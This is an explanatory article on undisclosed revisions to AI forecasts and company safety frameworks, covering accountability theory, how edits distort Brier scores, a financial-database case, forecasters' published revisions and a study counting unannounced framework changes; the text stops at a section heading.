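# Silent Revision of Public AI Forecasts and Safety Commitments

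## What silent revision is and why it matters for accountability

Silent revision is a change to a published text that the publisher does not disclose. The publisher may say nothing, or may announce a revision but leave that change out. Silent revision is easy on the web, where a publisher can replace a page in seconds and later readers see only the new version. It matters in artificial intelligence because forecasters and companies publish predictions and promises on ordinary web pages, and other people will want to check them years later.

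This section covers three kinds of text. An AI forecast states what AI systems will do, or what effects they will have, by some date, often with a probability. Officials, investors and researchers plan around such forecasts and later use them to decide whose judgement to trust. A model card, or the usually longer system card, describes a released AI model, the tests its developer ran and the model's known limits. People who build on the model or study it rely on the card to understand it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about those risks. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how such policies change, Zhu (2026) notes that regulators, auditors and the public consult them to find out what companies have promised.

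Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. The frameworks started as voluntary policies, but California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A company can therefore change what the law requires of it by rewording its own framework.

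### Address, file, version and record

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, intended that the content at a web address could change while the address stayed the same. In an early design note, W3C's *Generic Resources* (1996), he described what an address identifies as a "conceptual entity". Some of these entities have a fixed text, such as an RFC, one of the numbered memos that set out the internet's technical standards. Others have a text that changes all the time. In W3C's *Cool URIs don't change* (1998), he mentioned a magazine page whose address always led to the latest daily column, while each past column had its own dated address.

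That second essay urges site owners to keep addresses stable and explains how. The web server maps each address to a file, and the owner can point the address at a different file whenever the site needs it, so old links keep working. The same arrangement lets an owner replace the text without changing the address. Berners-Lee encountered a version of this after linking in 1999 to a television station's page of school closings. When the first big storm of 2000 came, the address still worked, but the page reported no closings and had a blank where the date should have been. The station's current list, which showed many closed schools, was at another address. A change in what a working address shows is usually called content drift. It is less obvious to the reader than link rot, where the address leads to no page at all.

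The address is the place from which the server sends a file, and the file is the exact sequence of bytes sent at a given moment. A version is a state of the text to which the publisher has given a label, such as "2.0" or a date. The international standard for records management, which the Digital Preservation Coalition quotes, defines a record as "information created, received, and maintained as evidence and as an asset". A web page becomes a record when somebody keeps it to show later what it contained.

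Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced the file of its safety framework under the same address or version number, a practice called same-label re-upload. Two people who each downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could then have different documents with the same name. Publishers can avoid this by using one general address for the current version and a separate address for every version, the pattern that underlies Memento, a protocol for reaching past states of web pages.

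A new file can also carry an unchanged policy. Microsoft replaced its framework file to repair broken lettering, such as "lor" where the text should have read "low or", without changing its commitments. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records, uses a test that fits this case. It considers a record uncorrupted as long as the message the record is meant to communicate is intact, even if some of its bits differ.

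A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. The comparison does not show what changed or whether the change mattered. Microsoft's repair altered the hash just as a withdrawn promise would have.

### Silent revision and other kinds of change

Publishers describe their revisions in several ways. A changelog lists the changes in each version, and a redline is a copy of the document that shows every deletion and insertion. Some companies only write an announcement. Zhu calls all of these the revision account, meaning the publisher's statement of what changed, and calls a change silent when a reader of that account would not learn of it.

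A developer may revise a commitment without publishing an explanation, or publish one that leaves out some of the changes. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, weakened a commitment to external testing of its safeguards between February and August 2025 and published nothing about the revision. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it did not mention that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. Because a single revision can contain both disclosed and undisclosed changes, Zhu examines one commitment at a time and does not grade whole documents as open or silent.

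Most edits are trivial, so the second test is whether a change is material. A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment requires, whom it binds, when it applies or what follows from it. A change of a few words can be material. For example, Google DeepMind once wrote that its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing, and later that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". A change to a forecast is material if it alters the probability, the event or the deadline.

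Several other kinds of change resemble silent revision:

- **Open revision** is a change that the publisher identifies. It can still weaken a promise. Meta's 2026 changelog states that the company's response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Readers may dislike the new rule, but they know about it.
- **Correction** repairs an error and leaves the substance alone. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its framework file to fix the spelling of a contributor's surname, without a notice. In March it corrected a link and added a page recording that it had done so. Only the February correction was silent, and neither was material.
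- **Deletion** takes a text, or an earlier version of it, out of public reach. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it wrote to meet California's law, has a changelog covering four versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so a reader can see its list of changes and cannot check it.
- **Relocation** moves a commitment to another document. Anthropic's commitments on security audits left the Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, and a counterpart appears in the compliance framework, but the revision account does not connect the two. Zhu's own first pass recorded one of these commitments as removed and reclassified it as relocated only on re-examination.
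- **Reinterpretation** changes what the publisher takes the words to mean and leaves the words as they were.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) contains an example of reinterpretation. OpenAI was treating this coding model as highly capable at cyberattack and defence, and its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, appeared to require certain safeguards before the company used any such model internally. In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long stretches. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators concluded the wording was not ambiguous. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI announced its own openly. Comparing versions of the framework or their hashes cannot detect this kind of change,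 because the text stays the same.

### What a forum needs in order to judge

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a single journalist, and the consequences range from criminal penalties to bad publicity. Because people often use "accountability" to mean little more than good behaviour, Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official or institution was accountable at all. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but his definition also applies well elsewhere.

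Putting information on a website is transparency, which Bovens holds is not enough for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A forecaster who posts predictions for anyone to read is a borderline case, and so is a company with a purely voluntary policy. Bovens accepts informal and self-imposed obligations, but he is less sure that the general public and interest groups count as forums, since they often have no means of judging or sanctioning the actor. A regulator that can fine a company for breaking its own framework fits the definition much more clearly.

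Accountability also comes after the fact. Olsen (2015), quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, begins his description of the process with "establishing facts". For a forecast or a promise, one of those facts is what the actor wrote, and the actor often controls the only public copy. Bovens does not discuss web pages, but to question and judge the actor, the forum needs four things from the written evidence.

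It needs the exact text. A summary is no substitute when the dispute turns on "will" or "may".

Holding someone to a forecast or promise requires knowing its date, because a forecast earns credit only if the forecaster made it before the outcome was known, and a promise covers only what the company did while it was in effect.

Accountability requires knowing who made a forecast or commitment. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who inside an organisation contributed what. A probability on an institute's website may be one analyst's estimate or the view of the whole institute, and the two deserve separate track records. The same issue arises with companies. Zhu counts only a company's own publications as its revision account and excludes remarks that employees make in a personal capacity.

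Finally, the forum needs some assurance that nothing is missing. This is probably the hardest of the four to supply, because a forum cannot ask about a forecast or clause it has never heard of. Zhu writes that an auditor who works only from the current text of a framework "inherits every silent change as the new baseline".

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Alder publishes its outlook and its policy on a single page. On Monday the page carries the date 1 March and the name of Alder's chief scientist. It gives a 70% chance that AI will handle most of the company's customer calls by the end of the following year. Below that it says, "We will have an outside team test every model before release." Somebody edits the page overnight. On Tuesday it is still dated 1 March, but the probability is 40% and the promise now reads, "We may have an outside team test new models before release."

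When the deadline passes, people still answer most of the calls, and Alder has released a model that no outsider tested. Yet anyone who now visits the page finds a forecast that leaned toward the correct outcome and a promise that Alder never broke. Because of the overnight edit, the forum no longer has Monday's text, and the unchanged date makes Tuesday's text look older than it is.

| What Alder does overnight | What the forum loses |
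|---|---|
| Changes both sentences and leaves the old date | The exact text and its date |
| Changes both sentences and prints the new date, without an account | The exact earlier text; the forum knows only that something may have changed |
| Replaces the scientist's name with "the Alder team" | The author |
| Deletes the forecast and keeps the promise | Assurance that nothing is missing |
| Moves the promise to a compliance document without a link | Assurance that nothing is missing; the promise looks withdrawn |
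| Publishes a dated, signed redline and keeps Monday's page at its own address | Nothing |
| Keeps every word and announces that a sister company counts as "an outside team" | Nothing; the argument is now about meaning |

A reader who saved Monday's page would have the lost text, though Alder could dispute when the copy was made or whether it was genuine. A reader who kept only the hash of Monday's file could show that Tuesday's file was different, but nobody could reconstruct the missing sentences from the hash. Proving the date would also require further evidence, such as a timestamp from an independent party.

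### Silence and intent

The example doesn't show why the page changed. The chief scientist may have had new evidence on Monday evening and a web editor may have forgotten to update the date, or someone at Alder may have wanted the old promise gone. The forum has the same difficulty in either case.

Zhu treats silence as something observable in the public record and draws no conclusion about motive from it. One innocent explanation is that the people who write a changelog list only the changes they had in mind. This draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which described how specialisation can keep every part of an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. It does not explain why companies in Zhu's data leave weakened commitments out of their accounts more often than strengthened ones. Even so, Zhu does not allege intent, because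 the people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe new measures they have championed.

A weaker text does not prove weaker conduct. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite. They add that without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them.

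## How an undated edit spoils the scoring of a forecast

A forecast is easier to judge than a safety policy, because anyone who knows the outcome can score the probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

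Anyone scoring a forecast needs to know the event the forecaster meant, the deadline, the probability, the date of issue and the source that will settle the outcome. All five usually appear on the same page, and whoever controls the page can change any of them.

### What each edit does to the score

Suppose a forecaster writes on 1 January that there is an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain professional exam by 31 December, as judged by the exam board's published results. No system passes until the following February, so the forecast scores 0.64. The table gives the score a later reader would calculate from the page if the forecaster had made a single edit without posting a notice.

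| Part of the forecast | Silent edit | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% becomes 40% | 0.16 |
| Deadline | 31 December becomes 31 March of the next year | 0.04 |
| Event | "Pass" becomes "come within ten points of passing", which one system did in October | 0.04 |
| Source | The exam board becomes the developers' own announcements, and one developer announced a pass in November | 0.04 |
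| Date of issue | The forecaster writes a new forecast of 5% on 20 December and dates it 1 January | 0.0025 |
| Whole forecast | It disappears | None |

Moving the deadline improves the score more than halving the probability, because it turns a miss into a hit. The backdated forecast scores best. By 20 December hardly anyone would expect a pass in the remaining eleven days, so a 5% forecast made then takes no skill, but it looks like foresight on a page dated 1 January.

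Forecasters are supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes, and a scoring rule can allow for this by weighting the score of each probability by how long it stood. Suppose a forecast gave an event an 80% chance for the first 300 days of the year and 40% for the last 65, and the event did not happen. Using squared error, where lower is better, the score is (300 × 0.64 + 65 × 0.16) / 365, or about 0.55, which gives the forecaster a little credit for the late correction. A scorer who has both probabilities but no date for the change can only place the score between 0.16 and 0.64, and one who sees only the final page will record 0.16.

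Deleting failed forecasts improves a forecaster's average score. If she makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, each hit scores 0.09 and each miss 0.49, for an average of 0.21. If she then deletes two of the three misses, the average falls to 0.14. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time and so on, would expect to average 0.14 only on questions where she could honestly say about 83%, so the deletions make the first forecaster look considerably better informed than she was.

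She could also improve the average by deleting forecasts before she knew any of the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Brier scores depend heavily on how uncertain the questions were. If she always gives the correct base rate, she will average 0.25 on even-odds questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. With fifty questions of each kind, her average is about 0.149. If she drops half of the even-odds questions, it falls to 0.115, although she has shown no skill on any question.

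### Why a forecaster would exaggerate

Forecasters like the Brier score because it rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance gets the lowest expected score by reporting 60%. This is no longer true if some of her misses will be edited out of the record.

Let b be the probability she believes, r the probability she reports, and q the chance that somebody erases the forecast if the event fails. An erased forecast costs her nothing. With probability b the event happens and she pays (1 − r)². With probability (1 − b)(1 − q) the event fails but the forecast survives, and she pays r². Her expected score is

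b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)(1 − q)r²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives b(1 − r) = (1 − b)(1 − q)r, so her best report is

r = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q))

If q is 0, this equals b. With b = 0.6, it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when q = 0.5, and about 0.94 when q = 0.9. If every miss disappears, she scores best by claiming certainty.

The formula also gives the probability that the event happened, given that the forecast is still there to read. Out of 100 forecasts like this one, 60 come true and 40 fail, and half of the failures vanish. Of the 80 that remain, 60 came true, which is exactly 75%, so a scorer who checks the forecaster's calibration will find it perfect. The surviving forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), while honest forecasts of 60% on all 100 events would have averaged 0.24. If all 100 exaggerated forecasts of 75% had survived, they would have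 averaged 0.2625, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

She doesn't have to do the erasing herself, as long as she can expect it. The result depends on misses vanishing more often than hits. If a careless site owner loses both at the same rate, her best report is b again. The formula also leaves out any consequences for her if somebody noticed.

### Analysts' recommendations that changed after the fact

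The best evidence of how changing old forecasts affects track records comes from finance. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) examined I/B/E/S, a database then run by Thomson Financial that held brokerage analysts' buy, hold and sell recommendations on American shares. According to *Are Some Stock Analysts Rewriting History?* (2007), fund managers and regulators used the database, and *The Wall Street Journal* used it to pick its annual list of the best analysts.

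The researchers had seven downloads of the database, made between 2000 and 2007. Each contained the whole history from October 1993 until about two months before the download, so any two should have had the same records for the years they both covered. The researchers matched the records by broker, company and date, and counted the differences between each download and the next.

| Change from one download to the next | Total across the seven downloads |
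|---|---|
| Different recommendation | 15,828 |
| Record deleted | 131,413 |
| Record added | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | about 23,800 |

Between the 2004 and 2005 downloads, 21.7% of the records changed, compared with only 1.6% between the last pair, from 2005 and 2007. To find out which version was right, Ljungqvist and colleagues took the 2007 download, which Thomson had by then cleaned, and reversed the changes that brokers had asked for after the fact. Between 10% and 30% of the records in each earlier download differed from this corrected history.

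They then tested whether the changes affected measures of skill. A standard method sorts analysts into five groups by how share prices moved around their recent upgrades and downgrades, then checks whether the top group still beats the bottom group over the next half-year. The top group did so in every download, but in three of the six older ones the gap was significantly larger than in the corrected history. It was 15.0% larger in the 2001 download, 20.5% larger in the 2002 download and 7.5% larger in the 2004 download. Anyone using those files would have overestimated how reliably good analysts stay good.

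The errors distorted measured investment returns in both directions. In the 2004 download, shares rose by an average of 2.30% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data, so the errors understated the value of the analysts' advice. But for the period before 2001, a strategy of following changes in the average recommendation looked 7.1% to 7.8% more profitable in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 downloads than in the corrected data. All the general findings that the researchers retested still held, but the sizes of the effects changed.

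Thomson disputed the study at first. An early draft reported that analysts' names had disappeared from thousands of records. The researchers withdrew that draft after the company gave them new information, as WatersTechnology reported in *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. When they returned with a new version in early 2007, Thomson's head of research told *Barron's* that they "really did a hatchet job". By that May, however, Thomson was telling selected clients in confidential guidance that tens of thousands of recommendations had changed by mistake. It also planned to publish an "as-was" version of the history.

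Thomson attributed most of the deletions and additions to edits in a table that translated brokers' own phrases, such as "market perform", into the database's five grades. When a broker's wording varied slightly, a clerk would sometimes overwrite the old phrase, and every past recommendation that used it dropped out of the next download. In September 2001 one broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers. Most of the altered recommendations changed because brokers had moved to simpler rating scales, often from five grades to three, and asked Thomson to restate their old recommendations on the new scale.

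In every download, bold recommendations, those furthest from the general view, were more likely than others to have changed. According to the 2007 news account, it was hard to see why else anyone would change the data in this way. The translation table is a fairly good explanation, since overwriting one phrase can remove all of a broker's "sell" ratings and leave the "buy" ratings alone. But that explanation comes from Thomson, and Brad Barber, a finance professor, told *Barron's* that giving analysts any say in how the database presented their picks "can only lead to bias".

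Authorship problems arose again in 2018, when the database's owner changed many of the codes that identify brokers and analysts. *LSEG IBES*, a page on WRDS, the Wharton service through which many academics get the data, warned that the change had probably reassigned 30.7% of analyst codes and suggested treating each download as a separate sample. *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)* (2023) matched the forecasts themselves and found reshuffled codes on only 2.87% of them, so the damage to track records was much smaller than the WRDS figure implied.

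### Keeping every vintage

Economists have the same difficulty with official statistics, which governments revise for good reasons and on a public schedule. They deal with it by keeping vintages, which are copies of the data as it stood on a stated date. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia built a collection of vintages so that a researcher could see, for example, what the central bank knew about the economy in February 1974.

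Their main example is American growth in the first quarter of 1977. The government first reported an annual rate of 5.2%, then revised it to 7.5% by August 1977, 8.9% by 1979 and 9.6% in late 1980. A change of method and sources in 1985 lowered it to 5.6%, and in May 1997 it became 4.9%. Someone who in early 1977 had given an 80% chance to growth above 6% would have scored 0.64 on the first report, 0.04 in August 1977 and 0.64 again in 1997, even though the forecast had not changed.

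A forecaster can avoid this by naming the data vintage that will settle the question. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* makes that easy for some series, because users can download just the first, second and third published values.

Assembling old vintages is much harder than saving them as they appear. The bank started saving some of the data in 1991, but for most of the earlier decades its staff and interns had to type in figures from printed government bulletins. When a bulletin did not make clear when the public could first have seen a number, Croushore and Stark left the number out until they were sure of the date, because entering it too early would give an imaginary past forecaster information that nobody had at the time.

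### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has had to reconstruct a dated record of its own forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Eli Lifland was on the team. Nine months later, after several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predictions, the two men went through their old statements and listed what each had believed and when. The group published this record as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

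The list tracks each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of it arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some entries have direct evidence. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in January 2025 that his median was 2027, and in February he wrote that it was now 2028 and gave his reasons.

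The authors acknowledge that many of the older entries are guesswork. They inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 entry of 2070 from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus. They based the November 2020 entry on a remark about the "point of no return" and the November 2023 entry on an estimate of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, neither of which is quite the same event as AGI. They found no numbers for 2013 to 2017. Lifland's median fell from 2050 in mid-2022 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he admits he has forgotten exactly why he made either of his two changes in 2024.

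The original 30% is more useful for scoring than the median derived from it. If the Metaculus question resolves as yes by 2040, the forecast scores 0.49, and otherwise 0.09. A median is a 50% forecast for one date, so it scores 0.25 whatever happens. Medians still show which way an opinion moved and, once AGI exists, how many years off the forecast was, but a proper score requires probabilities for several dates.

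The newspapers confused the median with the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the running total passes 50%. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, though the whole team still saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year.

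The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others then compared the old mode with a new figure that was roughly a median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The forecasters accept some of the blame, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

The project's website added to the confusion. Its interactive model opened with Lifland's settings, and reporters took the result for Kokotajlo's view, although a note on the page identified the settings as Lifland's. The project then switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings. A reader who visited before and after the switch would have seen the predicted dates change even though neither man had changed his mind. Readers could also find it hard to tell how far apart the two men were, because Lifland's personal median for the automation of coding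 was about a year and a half later than the date the model gave with his settings. He had adjusted for things the model left out.

This is a good example of open revision, because the project announced the switch. The same post mentions a paragraph that the authors had recently added to the foreword of *AI 2027* to stress that they had never been confident about the year. They put the label "Added Jan 2026" on their pointer to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the new model.

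In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts moved the other way. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that METR, which measures how long a coding task AI models can complete, had issued version 1.1 of its measurements, which showed a faster trend than version 1.0. The update also added newly released models and lowered one of the forecasting model's thresholds. It did not quantify the effect of each change, so a reader cannot tell how much of the shift came from the new version of the data and how much from events.

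The revision that matters most for scoring came in mid-2026, when the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. The authors conceded that in practice they had not thought much about the question, and that some of them had assumed the opposite. They edited the supplementary materials to match the new assumption and disclosed the edit.

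Suppose that governments halt the largest training runs in 2027 and no Automated Coder has appeared by 2030. A scorer should set aside any forecast made under the new rule, because its condition was not met. Kokotajlo's April forecast of mid-2028 is harder to score. If it allowed for slowdowns, it was too early, and if it did not, the scorer should set it aside as well. Because the project announced the edit, the scorer at least knows to look for the older supplementary text. But that text would not settle whether the forecast allowed for slowdowns, because it did not reliably describe the authors' assumptions.

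The AI Futures Project also scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In its mid-2026 update, it estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from the 65% it had used in April. It noted that the estimate depends on which measures it includes, and that it had dropped some older predictions, about test results in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from dropping those predictions. A sceptic can restore them and recalculate only because the project disclosed that it had removed them.

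### Few proven cases

Outsiders know about these edits because the project announced them. There are few established cases of an AI forecaster changing or deleting a prediction without saying so.

Proving a silent edit requires dated copies of the page from before and after the change, and some assurance that the forecaster did not post a notice elsewhere. People rarely keep such copies of blogs and company websites, although web archives hold some. The changes to the I/B/E/S database went on for years, even though many professionals used it, and came to light only because three academics had old downloads to compare. The shortage of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that silent edits are rare.

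Much of what a carmaker such as Tesla publishes about self-driving is not a forecast that anyone could score. A statement that a car has the hardware for full self-driving is a claim about the product, with no probability and often no deadline. If the company removed it, customers might lose evidence of a promise, but the statement could not have been given a Brier score anyway. A promise to deliver a feature by the end of a given year is closer to a scorable forecast, though the scorer would still have to guess how confident the company was. Companies also edit product pages when their products change. A missing or reworded Tesla page is therefore not enough to establish that the company silently revised a forecast.

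### Edited pages in tests of AI forecasters

Undated edits also cause trouble when the forecaster is an AI model and the edited pages belong to other people. The cleanest way to test a model is to ask it about future events and wait. That can take months or years, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They pick a date in the past, try to limit the model to information from before that date, and ask about events that have happened since.

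Many of these models can search the web, so the researchers tell the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. Paleka and colleagues show that this is unreliable. Site owners update pages without changing the stated publication date, and an old article may have a sidebar full of current headlines. Sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize.

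A model that reads such a page is no longer forecasting. If reading it raises the model's estimate of the group's chance of winning from 10% to 99%, its Brier score on that question drops from 0.81 to 0.0001.

Paleka and colleagues see two problems with filtering out pages that contain later information, as one research team did. Some leaks get past the filter, and the original version of a discarded page may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read that version and perhaps been misled, but the model is never given it, so it scores better than it should. To reproduce the past properly, researchers need the page as it was. Economists keep vintages for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues also cite the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many financial databases no longer carry the original figures, so a trading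 strategy tested on their data would benefit from a correction that investors did not get until later.

Even with perfect copies of old pages, later information would still leak in through today's search engine, which determines which pages appear. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They suggest searching a stored collection of pages from the period with simpler or older methods, and accept that the searches might be much worse.

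Answers can also leak through the choice of questions, even if no page has been edited. If researchers use only questions that have already resolved, the model may be able to work out the answer from that fact. In a 2025 test limited to such questions, the answer to whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 must be "no", since she would not have reached that age until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

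A model can also change while keeping the same name. Developers state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, and most do not alter its weights after release, but they can still edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic gave November 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for the model behind its Claude app, but the app's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. If a researcher had trusted the stated cutoff and tested the app on questions from that winter, the system prompt would already have given the model some of the answers.

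Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these leaks inflated any published result, and a leak that helps every model equally might not change the models' ranking. They recommend testing on events as recent as possible and, for serious claims, live trading on prediction markets. A live test keeps the answers away from the model, but somebody still has to store its predictions where nobody can edit them before scoring.

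## How much change in AI safety frameworks goes unreported

Silent revision is easier to document in safety frameworks than in forecasts, because companies label most versions of their frameworks and archives hold many of the old files. Zhu collected those versions, compared each with the next, and checked what the company had told readers about the differences. In the eight revisions that came with a changelog or an announcement, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The companies clearly identified 140 (36%) of them. They mentioned another 134 without explaining what had happened to the commitment, and did not mention the remaining 118.

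These figures come from the second version of the study, which Zhu released on 3 November 2026. The first version, from September, put the number left out altogether at 203 of 383. Some of the finer breakdowns here come from that first version.

### The documents and the commitments

The collection contains 43 framework files from the twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Nine of the 43 are re-uploads under the same label, and three are Korean-language editions from Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu also gathered nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance, to check whether promises removed from a framework appeared elsewhere. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive.

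Five companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had only one labelled version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven had made 19 revisions between them. Anthropic published redlines for five of these revisions, six others came with an itemised changelog, and four came with a prose announcement. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

Zhu's main analysis covers 12 of the 19 revisions: five with changelogs, three with announcements, and the four from xAI. The pooled figures exclude redlined revisions because a redline shows every edit, so their silent revision rate is zero by definition. Zhu includes the xAI revisions when measuring whether commitments grew weaker or stronger, but not when measuring silence, because xAI gave no account of its changes to check. Leaving them out probably means the overall rate understates how much readers are not told. In the first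 version's count, xAI made 68 material changes to existing commitments and told readers about none of them.

Zhu compared the old and new versions commitment by commitment. A commitment is a sentence in which the company binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". A plain statement such as "we test our models" also counts as a firm commitment. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new one that covered the same thing, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu then looked for commitments that appeared only in the new version. This produced 710 rows, each for one commitment in one revision, so a commitment that lasted through several versions can appear more than once.

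Zhu divides material changes into six kinds, and a change needs to fit only one:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI stopped covering the risk that a model could persuade people to change their beliefs |
| Threshold or trigger | Microsoft had promised to repeat its in-depth tests at least every six months, and now repeats them when a model's risks change materially |
| Actor | Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" |
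| Strength of the obligation | xAI wrote that it "would" take steps against an imminent threat, and later that it "may" |
| Disclosure | A company that used to publish its test results now gives them only to a regulator (an invented example) |
| Consequence | Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and later to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" |

Zhu ranks the strength of commitments by their verbs. "Must", "will" and the plain present tense are at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", then "recommend". When a company removes an item from a list of dangers its tests cover, Zhu counts the change as material if the item followed "including", but not if it followed "for example".

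Zhu considered simpler methods, but counting every edit would have filled the data with harmless rewording. Looking only at verbs would have missed most of the material changes, which concerned scope, actors or consequences.

### The strict and lenient rates

Zhu counted a material change as "announced" if someone who had read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A company could announce changes as a group, as long as it said which way the group had moved. OpenAI, for example, states in its changelog that it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

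A change is "partially announced" if the company mentioned the subject without giving the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft said it was "adjusting the cadence" of its in-depth tests, so a reader would know that the timetable had changed but not that Microsoft had removed the six-month minimum.

A change is "silent" if the published account of the revision doesn't mention even the subject of the change. OpenAI added a footnote that ordinarily exempts a model from additional safety measures if OpenAI distilled or fine-tuned it from one already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

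The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework between the December 2023 "Beta" and version 2 in April 2025. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unreported, is 24/42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only the 10 unannounced changes, is 10/42, or 0.24.

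Across all eight revisions, the strict rate is 64% (252 of 392) and the lenient rate is 30% (118 of 392). The strict rate suits readers who rely on the changelog to learn whether a promise has become weaker, while the lenient rate is enough for those who use it only to find which passages to compare in the two texts.

Zhu's 95% confidence interval for the strict rate, 59% to 69%, is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 392 changes as independent, but changes in the same revision share a changelog and the people who wrote it.

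The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If the coder splits one promise into three rows, a single omission from the changelog counts as three silent changes. In the first version, Zhu recalculated the rate by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, and the strict rate fell from 67% to 49%. When Zhu counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the rate was 66%.

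### Weakened promises and new ones

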